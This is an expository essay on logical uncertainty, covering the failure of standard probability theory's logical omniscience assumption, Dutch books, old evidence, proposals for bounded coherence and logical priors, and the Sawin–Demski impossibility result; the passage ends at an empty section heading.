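# Logical uncertainty and the errors it causes in reasoning about the far future and about self-modifying agents

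## What logical uncertainty is

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* with the example of a box that has one chute where a ball goes in and two where it can come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated chain of ramps and levers that carries the ball to one of the exits. Someone who does not know which machine is inside will be unsure where the ball comes out. But even someone who has the full blueprint and understands every part could still be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to follow through to the end.

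Not knowing which machine is in the box is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world is and which only observation can reduce. Someone who has the machine's blueprint but doesn't know what the machine will do has logical uncertainty. More thinking alone could reduce it, although dropping a ball in and watching would also settle the question.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the same distinction with a computer whose program one knows. Thinking doesn't help predict the output if it depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw, but one can work out the output if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. In an early draft, Garrabrant and colleagues describe how a person experiences this second kind of uncertainty. The person might start with a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as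 a number from 0 to 1) of 0.1 that some distant digit of pi is a 7. After enough calculation, the credence moves close to 0 or 1, even though the person has observed nothing new.

Nearly all real questions combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about what those facts imply. A poker player does not know the opponent's cards and cannot find them out by thinking. The player may also not have worked out which hands those cards could make, which takes only calculation. Suppose the box holds machine A or machine B, with equal chances. An observer has traced A completely and knows that it sends the ball to the top chute. The observer has traced only half of B and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that B sends the ball there too. The overall credence in the top chute is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Opening the box changes it to 1 if the machine is A and to 0.7 if it is B. Leaving the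 box shut and finishing the trace of B changes it to 1 if B also sends the ball to the top chute, and to 0.5 if B does not. The observer cannot tell from the 0.85 alone which uncertainty is larger, or which would take less work to resolve.

Even weighing evidence requires working out the logical consequences of hypotheses. To judge how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, a reasoner needs to know how probable the hypothesis makes that observation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a reasoner who cannot work this out does not know how much credit to give the hypothesis when the observation comes in. They contrast this reasoner with an imaginary player called Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his head. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in any given game. He is logically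 omniscient, meaning that he knows every logical consequence of his beliefs, and standard probability theory assumes that all reasoners are.

There is no sharp boundary around what a person "already knows". Anyone who understands the word "not" can see at once that "not not true" means the same as "true". With a dozen or more "nots" in front, as in an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the same person has to stop and apply a pattern, and it is unclear whether they knew the answer before they stopped. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat this as a matter of degree, with some inferences easier than others, instead of a clean split between known and unknown. They have come to prefer the name "computational uncertainty", which fits this view well because the reasoner lacks some number of computational steps. The older name remains common. The *Logical Uncertainty*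 wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses it but also describes the idea as "uncertainty about computations".

### Neighbouring kinds of doubt

Logical uncertainty differs from the uncertainty that chaos causes. When one pendulum hangs from the end of another, a tiny error in measuring the starting angle soon grows into an error as large as the swing. The uncertainty is empirical, because the forecast fails for lack of a precise enough measurement. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite case, an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions but can work out their consequences only very approximately. A better instrument would not help this agent. In practice the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together, since predicting a system that magnifies small errors also requires more careful arithmetic.

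Vagueness is also different from logical uncertainty. Even if we know that a man has exactly two hundred hairs, it may be unclear whether he is bald. No further measurement or calculation would settle the question, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. A digit of pi, however, is already odd or even, so a credence of 0.5 that it is odd describes the reasoner's uncertainty and does not mean that the digit is half odd. Fuzzy logic, a formalism in which a statement can be partly true, therefore suits baldness much better than it suits digits.

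Logical uncertainty is harder to distinguish from what philosophers call unawareness, the failure to think of a possibility at all. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026) gives the example of campaigns against eating beef. People who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, which spend more days in factory farms per calorie, so such a campaign could increase the total number of days that animals spend there. A campaigner who never thought of this possibility gave it no credence, not even a low one. In the box example, by contrast, the observer can list both exits and divide their credence between them.

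Ben_West nevertheless proposes treating unawareness as a kind of logical uncertainty, arguing that the campaigner had all the relevant facts and just hadn't worked out what they implied together. This seems right for the beef example. It can't be right for every case, because sometimes the unimagined possibility depends on a fact that nobody had yet observed. Ben_West grants that the most compelling reversals of judgment seem to be of this kind.

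### Proof, consistency and computing

Logical uncertainty also differs from undecidability, which is when a theory can neither prove nor refute a statement.

A formal theory consists of a language with an exact grammar, a list of starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof line by line without interpreting the sentences. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation, and it is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same sentence. Consistency is a minimum requirement because, by the ordinary rules of logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, and a theory that proves every sentence is useless.

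The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the counting numbers. Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction, by which a property that holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. One can code a computer program and each step of its run as numbers, so that a claim about what the program will print becomes a claim about arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein note that one can write a sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic that is true exactly when the Rube Goldberg machine drops the ball into the top chute. This is why so much of the literature is about probabilities for sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) sets out how someone who wants a probability for the output of a computation too demanding to run can express the output as a sentence of Peano arithmetic, or of the stronger set theory ZFC, and ask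 for the probability of that sentence.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted (the first incompleteness theorem) and cannot prove its own consistency (the second). So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and if its theorems are true, as nearly all mathematicians believe, it cannot refute that sentence either. A reasoner who works only from its axioms could think forever without settling whether it is consistent. By contrast, a routine calculation is sure to give the 87,653rd digit of pi, and the only question is whether anyone has done it.

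That contrast is clear in chosen examples but much less clear to a reasoner in the middle of a problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for all programs. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program whatever it answered. The same difficulty applies to finding proofs. A program can go through every possible proof in order of length and stop when it finds a proof of some chosen sentence. It halts exactly when the sentence has a proof, and no general method can determine whether it will halt. After a long, fruitless search, a reasoner often cannot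 tell whether the proof is a little further on or does not exist.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was in this position in 2016. Garrabrant and colleagues' draft gives the example of a known program that searches for a proof of the hypothesis for a large but finite time. Nobody could say then whether any such search would succeed. When someone proves a conjecture of this kind, they extend the reasoning about the numbers without changing the numbers themselves. Even after a proof is found, people may still not know whether a particular search runs long enough to reach one.

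Cases like this motivated a proposal to separate uncertainty about what is true from uncertainty about what a theory can prove. "Logical uncertainty" would cover only questions that some known procedure is sure to settle given enough computing, such as whether a certain enormous number is the product of exactly two primes. Mathematicians' doubt about the Riemann hypothesis in 2016 would count as "mathematical uncertainty", because nobody had a procedure that was sure to settle it. The main argument for the split is that if every question that matters in the physical world can be settled by a known procedure, a theory could ignore the rest and perhaps offer better guarantees. For example, an eavesdropper who wants to read an encrypted message usually has a method that would work, trying every key, and lacks only the time.

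The trouble with this split is that general truths are often the quickest way to particular ones. To find out how many orderings 100 objects have, one could in principle list them all, but the list would be far too long to finish. The general rule that n objects have n! orderings (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) gives the answer at once. Defenders of the split can correctly reply that a known procedure could always have settled the particular question. But a reasoner still needs some way to judge general claims before they are proved, so the broader use of the term seems more useful.

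A bounded reasoner, meaning one with limited time and memory for computing, needs procedures that can finish within those limits. Whether a procedure can do so depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. If a procedure needs n² steps on an input of length n, an input of length 100 takes 10,000 steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the same machine takes about 40 trillion years on the same input. Theorists use polynomial time as their standard for feasibility. The standard is rough, since a procedure that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps also meets it but would take far too long to run. Still, it gives a definite meaning to the idea of a reasoner who can do some calculations and not others.

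### Why it became a problem for AI

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. It entered agent foundations, the study of what an idealised agent would need to reason and choose well, largely through the research agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI. They wanted to understand how to build AI systems that are smarter than people and reliably pursue their goals, and they listed logical uncertainty as one of four topics this would require. They argue that an agent faces logical uncertainty whenever it tries to work out where a plan would lead, what a program would do once started, or what follows from a new observation. An agent is also part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world, so it cannot compute everything the world will do.

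Soares and Fallenstein single out an agent's judgment of its own successor, meaning an agent that it builds or that results when it rewrites itself. They compare two military systems. Existing methods might verify that a "smart" drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an artificial general that runs a whole war would be harder to verify because it has far more freedom and can devise strategies that nobody foresaw. An agent that designs a more capable successor faces the same difficulty as those verifying the general, and what the successor does depends on whether the agent's judgment was sound. Soares and Fallenstein admit that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would need no special treatment here. They study the case separately because human designers are fallible and the stakes are so high.

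Soares and Fallenstein use an analogy with chess to explain why they work on the theory before building systems and seeing how they reason. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because its moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, do not follow necessarily from one another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the full tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build such a player, but the description showed programmers what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning about consequences. The analogy has limits, and they concede that in many cases the application has come before the theory. Steam engines, for example, were in use long before thermodynamics. They claim only that theory should come first where a mistake could kill people, and their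 argument depends more on how bad they expect the mistakes to be than on the history of chess.

On 9 January 2015, MIRI's *New report* announced a paper by the same two authors devoted entirely to logical uncertainty, the third of six setting out the institute's agenda. In the abstract, they describe a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs, and they concede that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning yet existed. Ten years later, Demski and colleagues had proved some first results about when an agent has no motive to change its later versions, but they named computational uncertainty as one of the problems still to be solved before those results could be made realistic.

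## Why standard probability theory assumes it away

*Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) defines a probability over sentences with three rules. Every logical truth gets probability 1 and every contradiction gets 0. If A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). If A and B cannot both be true, then the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). The implication rule follows from the other two. If A implies B, then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not B) is at most 1. Since P(not B) is 1 − P(B), P(A) is at most P(B).

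Standard probability theory rules out logical uncertainty by requiring that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A implies B when there is no possible case in which A is true and B is false. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every possible case, so every sentence, including "1+1=2", implies it. Since P(1+1=2) is 1, every theorem must also have probability 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of it as of 1+1=2. If it is false, their credence in it must be 0. A credence of 0.1 breaks the laws either way, although the laws provide no method for finding the digit.

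The argument works equally well if we replace "1+1=2", which may seem unrelated, with the axioms of Peano arithmetic, since the digit of pi follows from them.

Textbooks usually assign probabilities to sets of possible states of the world, which leaves no room for logical uncertainty. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) uses the example of the sixth decimal digit of pi, which is 2. The weather differs from one possible state to another, but this digit is 2 in all of them, so a reasoner who divides their credence among the states cannot be unsure of it.

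### Bets that are sure to lose

The best-known argument for obeying the probability laws concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents, and the bookmaker can guarantee this without knowing anything about the weather. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor is safe from every Dutch book if and only if their prices obey the probability laws.

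Now suppose the bettor has a credence of 0.1 that the sixth decimal digit of pi is 2. For 10 cents, they will sell a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. By de Finetti's definition this is a Dutch book, because the bettor loses in every possible state. But the bookmaker won by knowing a logical fact that the bettor didn't, and losing that way is no more irrational than losing to a bookmaker who knows that a horse race is fixed.

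Defenders of the betting argument say that the bookmaker is only an illustration. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, holds that doubts about whether a cunning bettor is really waiting affect only the "dramatic device" and not the underlying logic. On this view, the loss matters because it reveals an inconsistency in how the bettor values things. That is convincing for the weather, where anyone can see that the two tickets together are worth exactly $1 and that $1.20 is too much to pay for them. The pi ticket is also worth exactly $1, but only someone who knows the digit can see it. The argument starts from the assumption that the bettor can tell which outcomes are possible, so it gives no independent reason to think that a rational bettor must know the digit.

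Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice are a standard foundation of the theory, saw the difficulty. In a 1967 passage that Seidenfeld and colleagues quote, he considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory "even laudable" for this reason. He wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, and suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. One obstacle is that deciding how long to think also takes thought.

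### Evidence that was already known

One might accept logical omniscience as a simplification, like a frictionless surface in mechanics, and still use the theory for learning from observation. But the assumption affects that too. Bayes' rule gives the credence in a theory T after learning evidence E as

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E).

In Bayes' rule, P(E | T) is the probability of the evidence E if the theory T is true. This probability should be 1 when T implies E, so using the rule requires knowing what T implies.

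The philosopher Clark Glymour found a case where this matters. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves around the orbit slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had established this more than half a century before 1915, when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. Physicists rightly took this as strong support for the theory. But they already knew about Mercury's orbit, so the probability of that evidence, P(E), was 1. Its probability given the theory, P(E | T), was also 1, because what is certain stays certain whatever else one supposes. Bayes' rule then gives P(T | E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T), so by this calculation Mercury's orbit gave relativity no support. Glymour called this an absurdity, and philosophers know it as the problem of old evidence.

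One reply is to ask how much the evidence would have raised a physicist's credence if the physicist hadn't already known it. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, allows that some version of this might explain why Mercury's orbit still counts as good evidence today, when it no longer changes anyone's mind. It can't explain why Einstein's own confidence rose. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, doubts that it explains even why the evidence still counts today, because there may be no fact about what someone would have believed without the evidence, and in some cases nobody would have thought of the theory.

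Eells suggests instead that E is evidence for T if learning E raised the person's credence in T at the time. He accepts that whether E counts as evidence then depends on the order of discovery. Suppose the credence in T starts at 0.5 and would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. Learning E first raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7, but learning E after F lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8.

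Garber has a better explanation of Einstein's case, and Eells agrees with the main idea. In 1915 Einstein learned that his equations implied the known motion of Mercury. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen this on first writing the equations down, and their initial credence in the theory would already have reflected it. Real physicists have to discover what their theories imply, and the discovery can change their minds as much as a new observation can. Garber concludes that a theory of learning from experience is incomplete without an account of learning logical facts. He also objects to treating logical and empirical ignorance so differently, since not knowing the smallest prime above a million seems no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

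### The case for leaving probability alone

People assign probabilities to unproved statements, apparently without harm, so standard probability theory may not need repair. The essay *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* defends ordinary probability with the example of a robot that gets a cookie if it correctly guesses the last digit of the trillionth prime within ten seconds. The robot can't calculate the digit in time, but guessing is better than not answering, and an agent whose bets follow consistent preferences acts as if it had probabilities. The essay draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated deduction as the special case of probability theory in which all probabilities are 0 or 1. If he is right, the laws of probability already apply to arithmetic, and the robot only needs a way to apply them when its time is limited.

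One proposal is to limit how much a robot can deduce and have it spread its credence as evenly as the proved facts allow. Take three statements, A, B and C. Before the robot proves anything, there are eight combinations of true and false, and A is true in four of them, so P(A) is 4/8. Proving that at least one of the statements is true removes one combination, which makes P(A) 4/7. If the robot then proves that A and B can't both be true, P(A) falls to 2/5, and proving the same of A and C lowers it to 1/4. Finally, proving that B and C can't both be true raises P(A) to 1/3, even though that theorem isn't about A.

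This is a sensible way to guess, and it shows that the sum and product rules can still hold under logical uncertainty. But it changes when the rule about implication applies. "A implies B" has no effect on the robot's credences until the robot has derived it, whereas in the standard theory it applies from the start. The essay therefore revises the standard theory in much the way that the theory's critics want.

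The robot must also keep track of how its statements are connected. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Shortcuts exist in easy cases, but a bounded reasoner cannot rely on being able to enforce even the remaining rules in every case.

The probability laws also don't determine what the credences should be before proofs are found. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls Gödel's example of the claim that for each n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of pi. Gödel thought that the claim's probability approaches 1 as one checks larger n. The logician George Boolos asked for which n it would pass 0.999, and the laws don't determine the answer. MacFie compares the standard argument for those laws to a proof whose premise is that people are ignorant of physical facts. That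 premise fails when people are instead ignorant of what follows from facts they already have, so someone must check whether the same steps still work.

### Probabilities that change with thought

I. J. Good proposed letting probabilities change as a person thinks. The person need not be coherent now but should become more coherent with every logical discovery. When they learn that T implies E, they set P(E | T) to 1 and adjust their other credences to fit.

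This describes people's behavior quite well, but Garber finds that it gives them too little guidance. Suppose someone's credence in T is 0.4 and their credence in "T and E" is 0.3. Once they learn that T implies E, the two numbers must be equal. Good's rule lets them lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The rule also still treats logical and empirical learning differently, a difference Garber wants to remove. Worst of all, it doesn't help with the Mercury case. There P(E) is already 1, so P(E | T) is too, and the rule has nothing to adjust when Einstein finishes his calculation.

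Seidenfeld and colleagues describe another of Good's devices, the "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who knows more than the statistician and reports only part of it. In their example, a statistician knows pi only as far as 3.14159 and wants the next digit. A square with its corners on a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area. The assistant picks random points in the circle and reports whether each falls in a certain region, without revealing that the region is this square. The statistician starts by treating every possible size for the region as equally likely. After 10¹⁶ points, a fraction 0.63661977 of which fall inside the region, the statistician is more than 99.9% sure that it covers between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 of the circle. Only a 2 as the next digit of pi fits that range.

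The statistician's credences here all obey the probability laws only because the assistant hides what the region is. A coherent statistician who knew that the region was the square would have had to be certain of its size before seeing the first point. Seidenfeld and colleagues also object that the method needs a suitable substitute for the unknown quantity, and it is unclear how statisticians could state precisely which logical facts they are overlooking.

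### Asking for less coherence

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the probability laws should refer to what a person knows instead of what is logically possible. A sentence must then have probability 1 only if the person knows it is true, and probabilities must add up only if the person knows the sentences exclude each other. Hacking uses "know" strictly, so a person can know A, and know that if A then B, but not know B because they have never put the two together. He adjusts the Dutch book argument to match by requiring that the bookmaker know no more than the bettor.

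This removes the unfair bookmaker, but Eells argues that it also weakens the coherence requirement too much. A person who gives 0.9 to "the digit is a 7" and 0.9 to "the digit is a 3" satisfies Hacking's rules as long as they haven't noticed that a digit can't be both. In effect, Hacking requires only that people not know they are incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues later weakened the Dutch book by limiting the bookmaker's computing power instead. They add that waiting for a proof leaves open what the credences should be in the meantime.

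Garber instead thinks of probability theory as a pocket calculator that a scientist uses for one problem at a time, entering only the sentences that matter for that problem. The calculator treats each sentence as a unit with no inner structure, so the laws of probability let "the digit is a 7" have any probability. Garber then adds "T implies E" as one more such sentence. His only special rule for it is that anyone certain of both T and "T implies E" must be certain of E. He proves that almost every sentence of this kind can still have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The scientist is effectively considering some possibilities that are logically impossible. Others have developed this idea by spreading credence over complete theories.

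This addition lets old evidence support a new theory. In Garber's numerical example, the scientist is certain of E and divides their credence as follows.

| | T implies E | T does not imply E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| T is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the scientist discovers that T implies E, only the first column remains, and the credence in T rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. This happens because the scientist thought the implication much more likely if T is true (0.75) than if T is false (about 0.17). With other starting numbers, the same discovery could leave the credence unchanged or lower it. Garber proves that a rise is possible and leaves it to historians to check whether Einstein and others had such credences.

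Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability, tried to show when learning that a theory T implies known evidence E should raise the credence in T. One of his conditions is that learning that T implies either E or "not E" should not lower the credence in T. Eells tests this on a scientist who is sure of E, has a credence of 0.6 in T, and thinks T equally likely to imply E or "not E". If T implies one of them, there is an even chance that it implies "not E" and is therefore false. The scientist's credence in T, given that it implies one or the other, is then at most 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the condition fails. Yet learning that T implies E could still greatly increase this scientist's confidence in T. Eells doubts that any general formula covers all such cases and recommends studying them one by one.

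Eells's more serious objection is that Garber asks both too much and too little. Garber still requires certainty about every tautology, which is a sentence made true by how "and", "or" and "not" combine its parts. A tautology with 50 parts has a truth table of more than a quadrillion rows, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that recognises every tautology. Yet Garber allows any probability for "everything that is red is red", because that sentence can be treated as a single unit. Eells thinks the requirements should depend on how complex a logical fact is, but he does not offer a measure of complexity.

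Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also works with a limited set of sentences. It restricts the rules of inference within that set, so that two logically equivalent sentences do not automatically count as the same claim. Seidenfeld and colleagues object to both this proposal and Garber's on the grounds that the gaps in a real person's reasoning needn't fall where the restricted rules put them, and that neither proposal explains how a person with such credences should decide what to do.

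In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) give a theory of decision that describes a state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. As the person's attention shifts, new "obvious" logical facts become available, and the person then picks the option with the highest expected value. This fits the experience of knowing something but failing to think of it at the right moment. But the theory still needs an account of which logical facts are obvious, which is close to the measure that Eells was missing.

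### Measuring how incoherent a reasoner is

Seidenfeld and colleagues accept that anyone unsure about mathematics is incoherent, and ask how incoherent they are. Rounding coherent probabilities to ten decimal places can make them slightly incoherent, while rounding them to two can make them much more so.

They measure the fault by dividing the sure loss by the amount at risk. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and someone will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for $1 tickets on them. Buying all three costs $1.50 and returns $1, so the sure loss is 50 cents, a third of the amount at risk. In general, if the prices add up to q and q is more than 1, the highest rate of sure loss is (q − 1)/q. Prices that added up to $1.10 would give a rate of about 9%. For a single credence in a mathematical claim, one version of the measure is the credence's distance from the truth. A credence of 0.1 that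 the digit is a 7 has a rate of 0.9 if it is a 7 and 0.1 if it isn't.

The approach also gives incoherent people a reason to use Bayes' rule. Suppose someone has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in three events, exactly one of which will happen. These add up to 0.8 rather than 1. Now suppose they must price a $1 ticket on the third event against the first, with the bet called off if the second happens. They can set the price at 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 60 cents, as a coherent Bayesian would, without increasing their rate of loss.

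Even without an assistant, and knowing that the proportion is 2/π, the statistician with the square and the circle can start from evenly spread credences, which are incoherent, and update them on the random points by Bayes' rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the credences will almost surely concentrate on the true value and that this measure of incoherence will shrink to 0. The computation serves as data, which is what Savage's bettor needed. But the theorem covers the long run, and it assumes repeated independent samples whose probabilities the reasoner can state coherently for each possible answer. That suits estimating a number much better than judging a conjecture, because a failed search for a proof is not a random sample.

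A reasoner also can't calculate how far their credence is from the truth before they know the answer, and trying to minimize that distance on average would lead them to choose the wrong credence. For example, about one in ten distant digits of pi is a 7. Someone who always gives "this digit is a 7" a credence of 0 is off by 0.1 on average, while someone who gives it the sensible credence of 0.1 is off by 0.18.

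## Probability over worlds that may be impossible

The main proposals for what credences should be before a proof is found start with an ideal reasoner who has finished thinking, then turn to how a bounded reasoner could approach that ideal.

The ideal uses the notion of a world, which here means an assignment of true or false to every sentence of a formal language. A world must make all the theorems of some base theory true, such as those of Peano arithmetic, and no contradiction may follow from the sentences that are true in it. Logicians call such an assignment a complete consistent theory. Credences are coherent with respect to the base theory if they meet three conditions:

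- Every theorem has probability 1.
- If the theory proves that two sentences are equivalent, they have the same probability.
- For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that any coherent credences amount to a probability measure over complete consistent theories, or worlds. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A coherent reasoner can be unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the worlds differ on that, but must be certain of every digit of pi, because all the worlds agree on them. *Inductive Coherence* describes coherent credences as representing what a reasoner might know after thinking forever.

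A bounded reasoner can't tell which assignments of truth values are consistent, so it has to start with too many. It gives some credence to every assignment that looks consistent so far, drops an assignment when it finds a contradiction, and shares that assignment's credence among the rest. For example, it keeps worlds with the wrong 87,653rd digit of pi until the digit is calculated. It can have a credence of 0.1 in a claim about that digit only because it still includes some impossible worlds.

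Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, works with finite descriptions of worlds. Each specifies how a limited number of individuals relate to one another, and there are finitely many descriptions for each limit, or depth. Some descriptions are impossible, and no general procedure can identify which. However, if one keeps refining an impossible description by adding individuals, at some depth every refinement contains a contradiction visible from its form alone. The number of descriptions grows faster than exponentially with depth, which makes this method difficult to use. A reasoner also needs to know how much credence to give each description before its contradictions appear. A logical prior provides this by assigning probabilities to sentences before any theorem is learned.

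### Drawing a theory at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) builds a theory by drawing random sentences one at a time. A simple random grammar generates each sentence symbol by symbol, so shorter sentences are more likely. The process discards any sentence that contradicts those already accepted and draws another. It never stops, but it settles any particular sentence after finitely many draws. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

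Suppose a language has only four sentences, "A", "not A", "B" and "not B", each equally likely to be drawn, and A implies B. If the first draw is "A", then A is true. If it is "not A" or "not B", then A is false. If it is "B", the next relevant draw is equally likely to be "A" or "not A". So P(A) = 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the same reasoning gives P(B) = 5/8. A reasoner who had not noticed that A implies B would still accept "A" if it was drawn after "not B", and would give both A and B a probability of 1/2.

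Demski shows that these probabilities obey the laws of probability. A provable sentence never contradicts anything accepted before it, so it eventually enters the theory and has probability 1. A contradiction never enters, so it has probability 0. If A implies B, a theory that contains A can't accept anything that rules out B, so B eventually enters too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

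Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates it. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws sentences until A or "not A" comes up. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a fixed time and withdraws the latest sentence if it finds one. When the run ends, the program records the result and starts another with a slightly longer search time. Every contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so undetected ones become rare, and the share of runs that end in A approaches the probability that the exact process would give A.

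### Learning a general claim from its instances

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther, 2012) seeks a prior under which evidence can confirm universal claims. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose someone numbers the swans 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives a credence of 0.1 to all swans being white and another 0.1 to every numbered swan being white but some unnumbered swan not being white. No observation of a numbered swan can distinguish these two cases, so even after infinitely many white swans, the credence that all swans are white can rise no higher than 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

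Gaifman's condition removes the second kind of world. It requires that

P(for every x, φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and … and φ(n)) as n grows.

Suppose the credence that all swans are white is again 0.1, and that each white swan observed halves the weight on the alternatives, which starts at 0.9. After one white swan, the credence is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. After ten, it is above 0.99, and it approaches 1 as more are observed. Any starting credence above 0 would also approach 1, but a credence of 0 would stay at 0.

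This is why Hutter and his co-authors combine Gaifman's condition with a partial ban on dogmatism, meaning credences of 0 or 1 that have no basis in proof. The ban can't be complete. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent, they can't refute the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so a complete ban would require giving that sentence a probability above 0. But the axioms prove, for each number separately, that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Gaifman's condition then gives probability 1 to the claim that no number does, which leaves 0 for inconsistency.

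### The Sawin–Demski result

Even a weaker ban causes problems when a computer must approximate the credences. The result concerns Π1 and Π2 sentences. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can check ψ for any given number, as in "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y)", as in "for every number there is a larger prime".

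Suppose a program can approximate a set of credences that meet some plausible coherence conditions, and that the credence in each true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as examples accumulate. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a July 2013 workshop that some short true Π2 sentences then end up with arbitrarily low credences. MIRI released their report in December 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues restate the result by saying that a belief state with a computable approximation cannot be non-dogmatic, weakly coherent and able to learn Π1 sentences in this way all at once. They add that a fully coherent belief state with a computable approximation cannot learn Π1 sentences in this way even if it is allowed to be dogmatic.

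A simplified argument shows why. Suppose a program produces a sequence of estimates for each sentence, and the estimates approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. If a Π2 sentence is false, there is some x for which no y works. The statement that no y works for this x is a true Π1 sentence, so its estimates approach 1 and those of the Π2 sentence approach 0. Suppose also that no true Π2 sentence has estimates that approach 0. Then a Π2 sentence is true exactly when its estimates eventually stay above some positive level. Every claim of the form "for every x there is a y" could then be rewritten in the form "there is a stage such that, for every later stage", with only a computable check inside. A standard theorem of logic rules out such a general translation, so the estimates for some true Π2 sentence must approach 0.

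Each proposal therefore gives something up. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther keep the learning requirement, but no program can approximate their prior. Demski gives up the learning requirement but has a computable approximation, and Garrabrant and colleagues later made the same choice in their theory of logical induction. One could instead keep both and accept credences near 0 in some true Π2 sentences, but that seems the worst choice because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of 0.

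Giving up the learning requirement seems to do the least damage. If the credences are coherent in the limit, the credence in every universal claim provable from the axioms still converges to 1. The loss affects only universal claims that are true but unprovable from the axioms, and no finite calculation would settle any of those.

### What the 2026 theorems add

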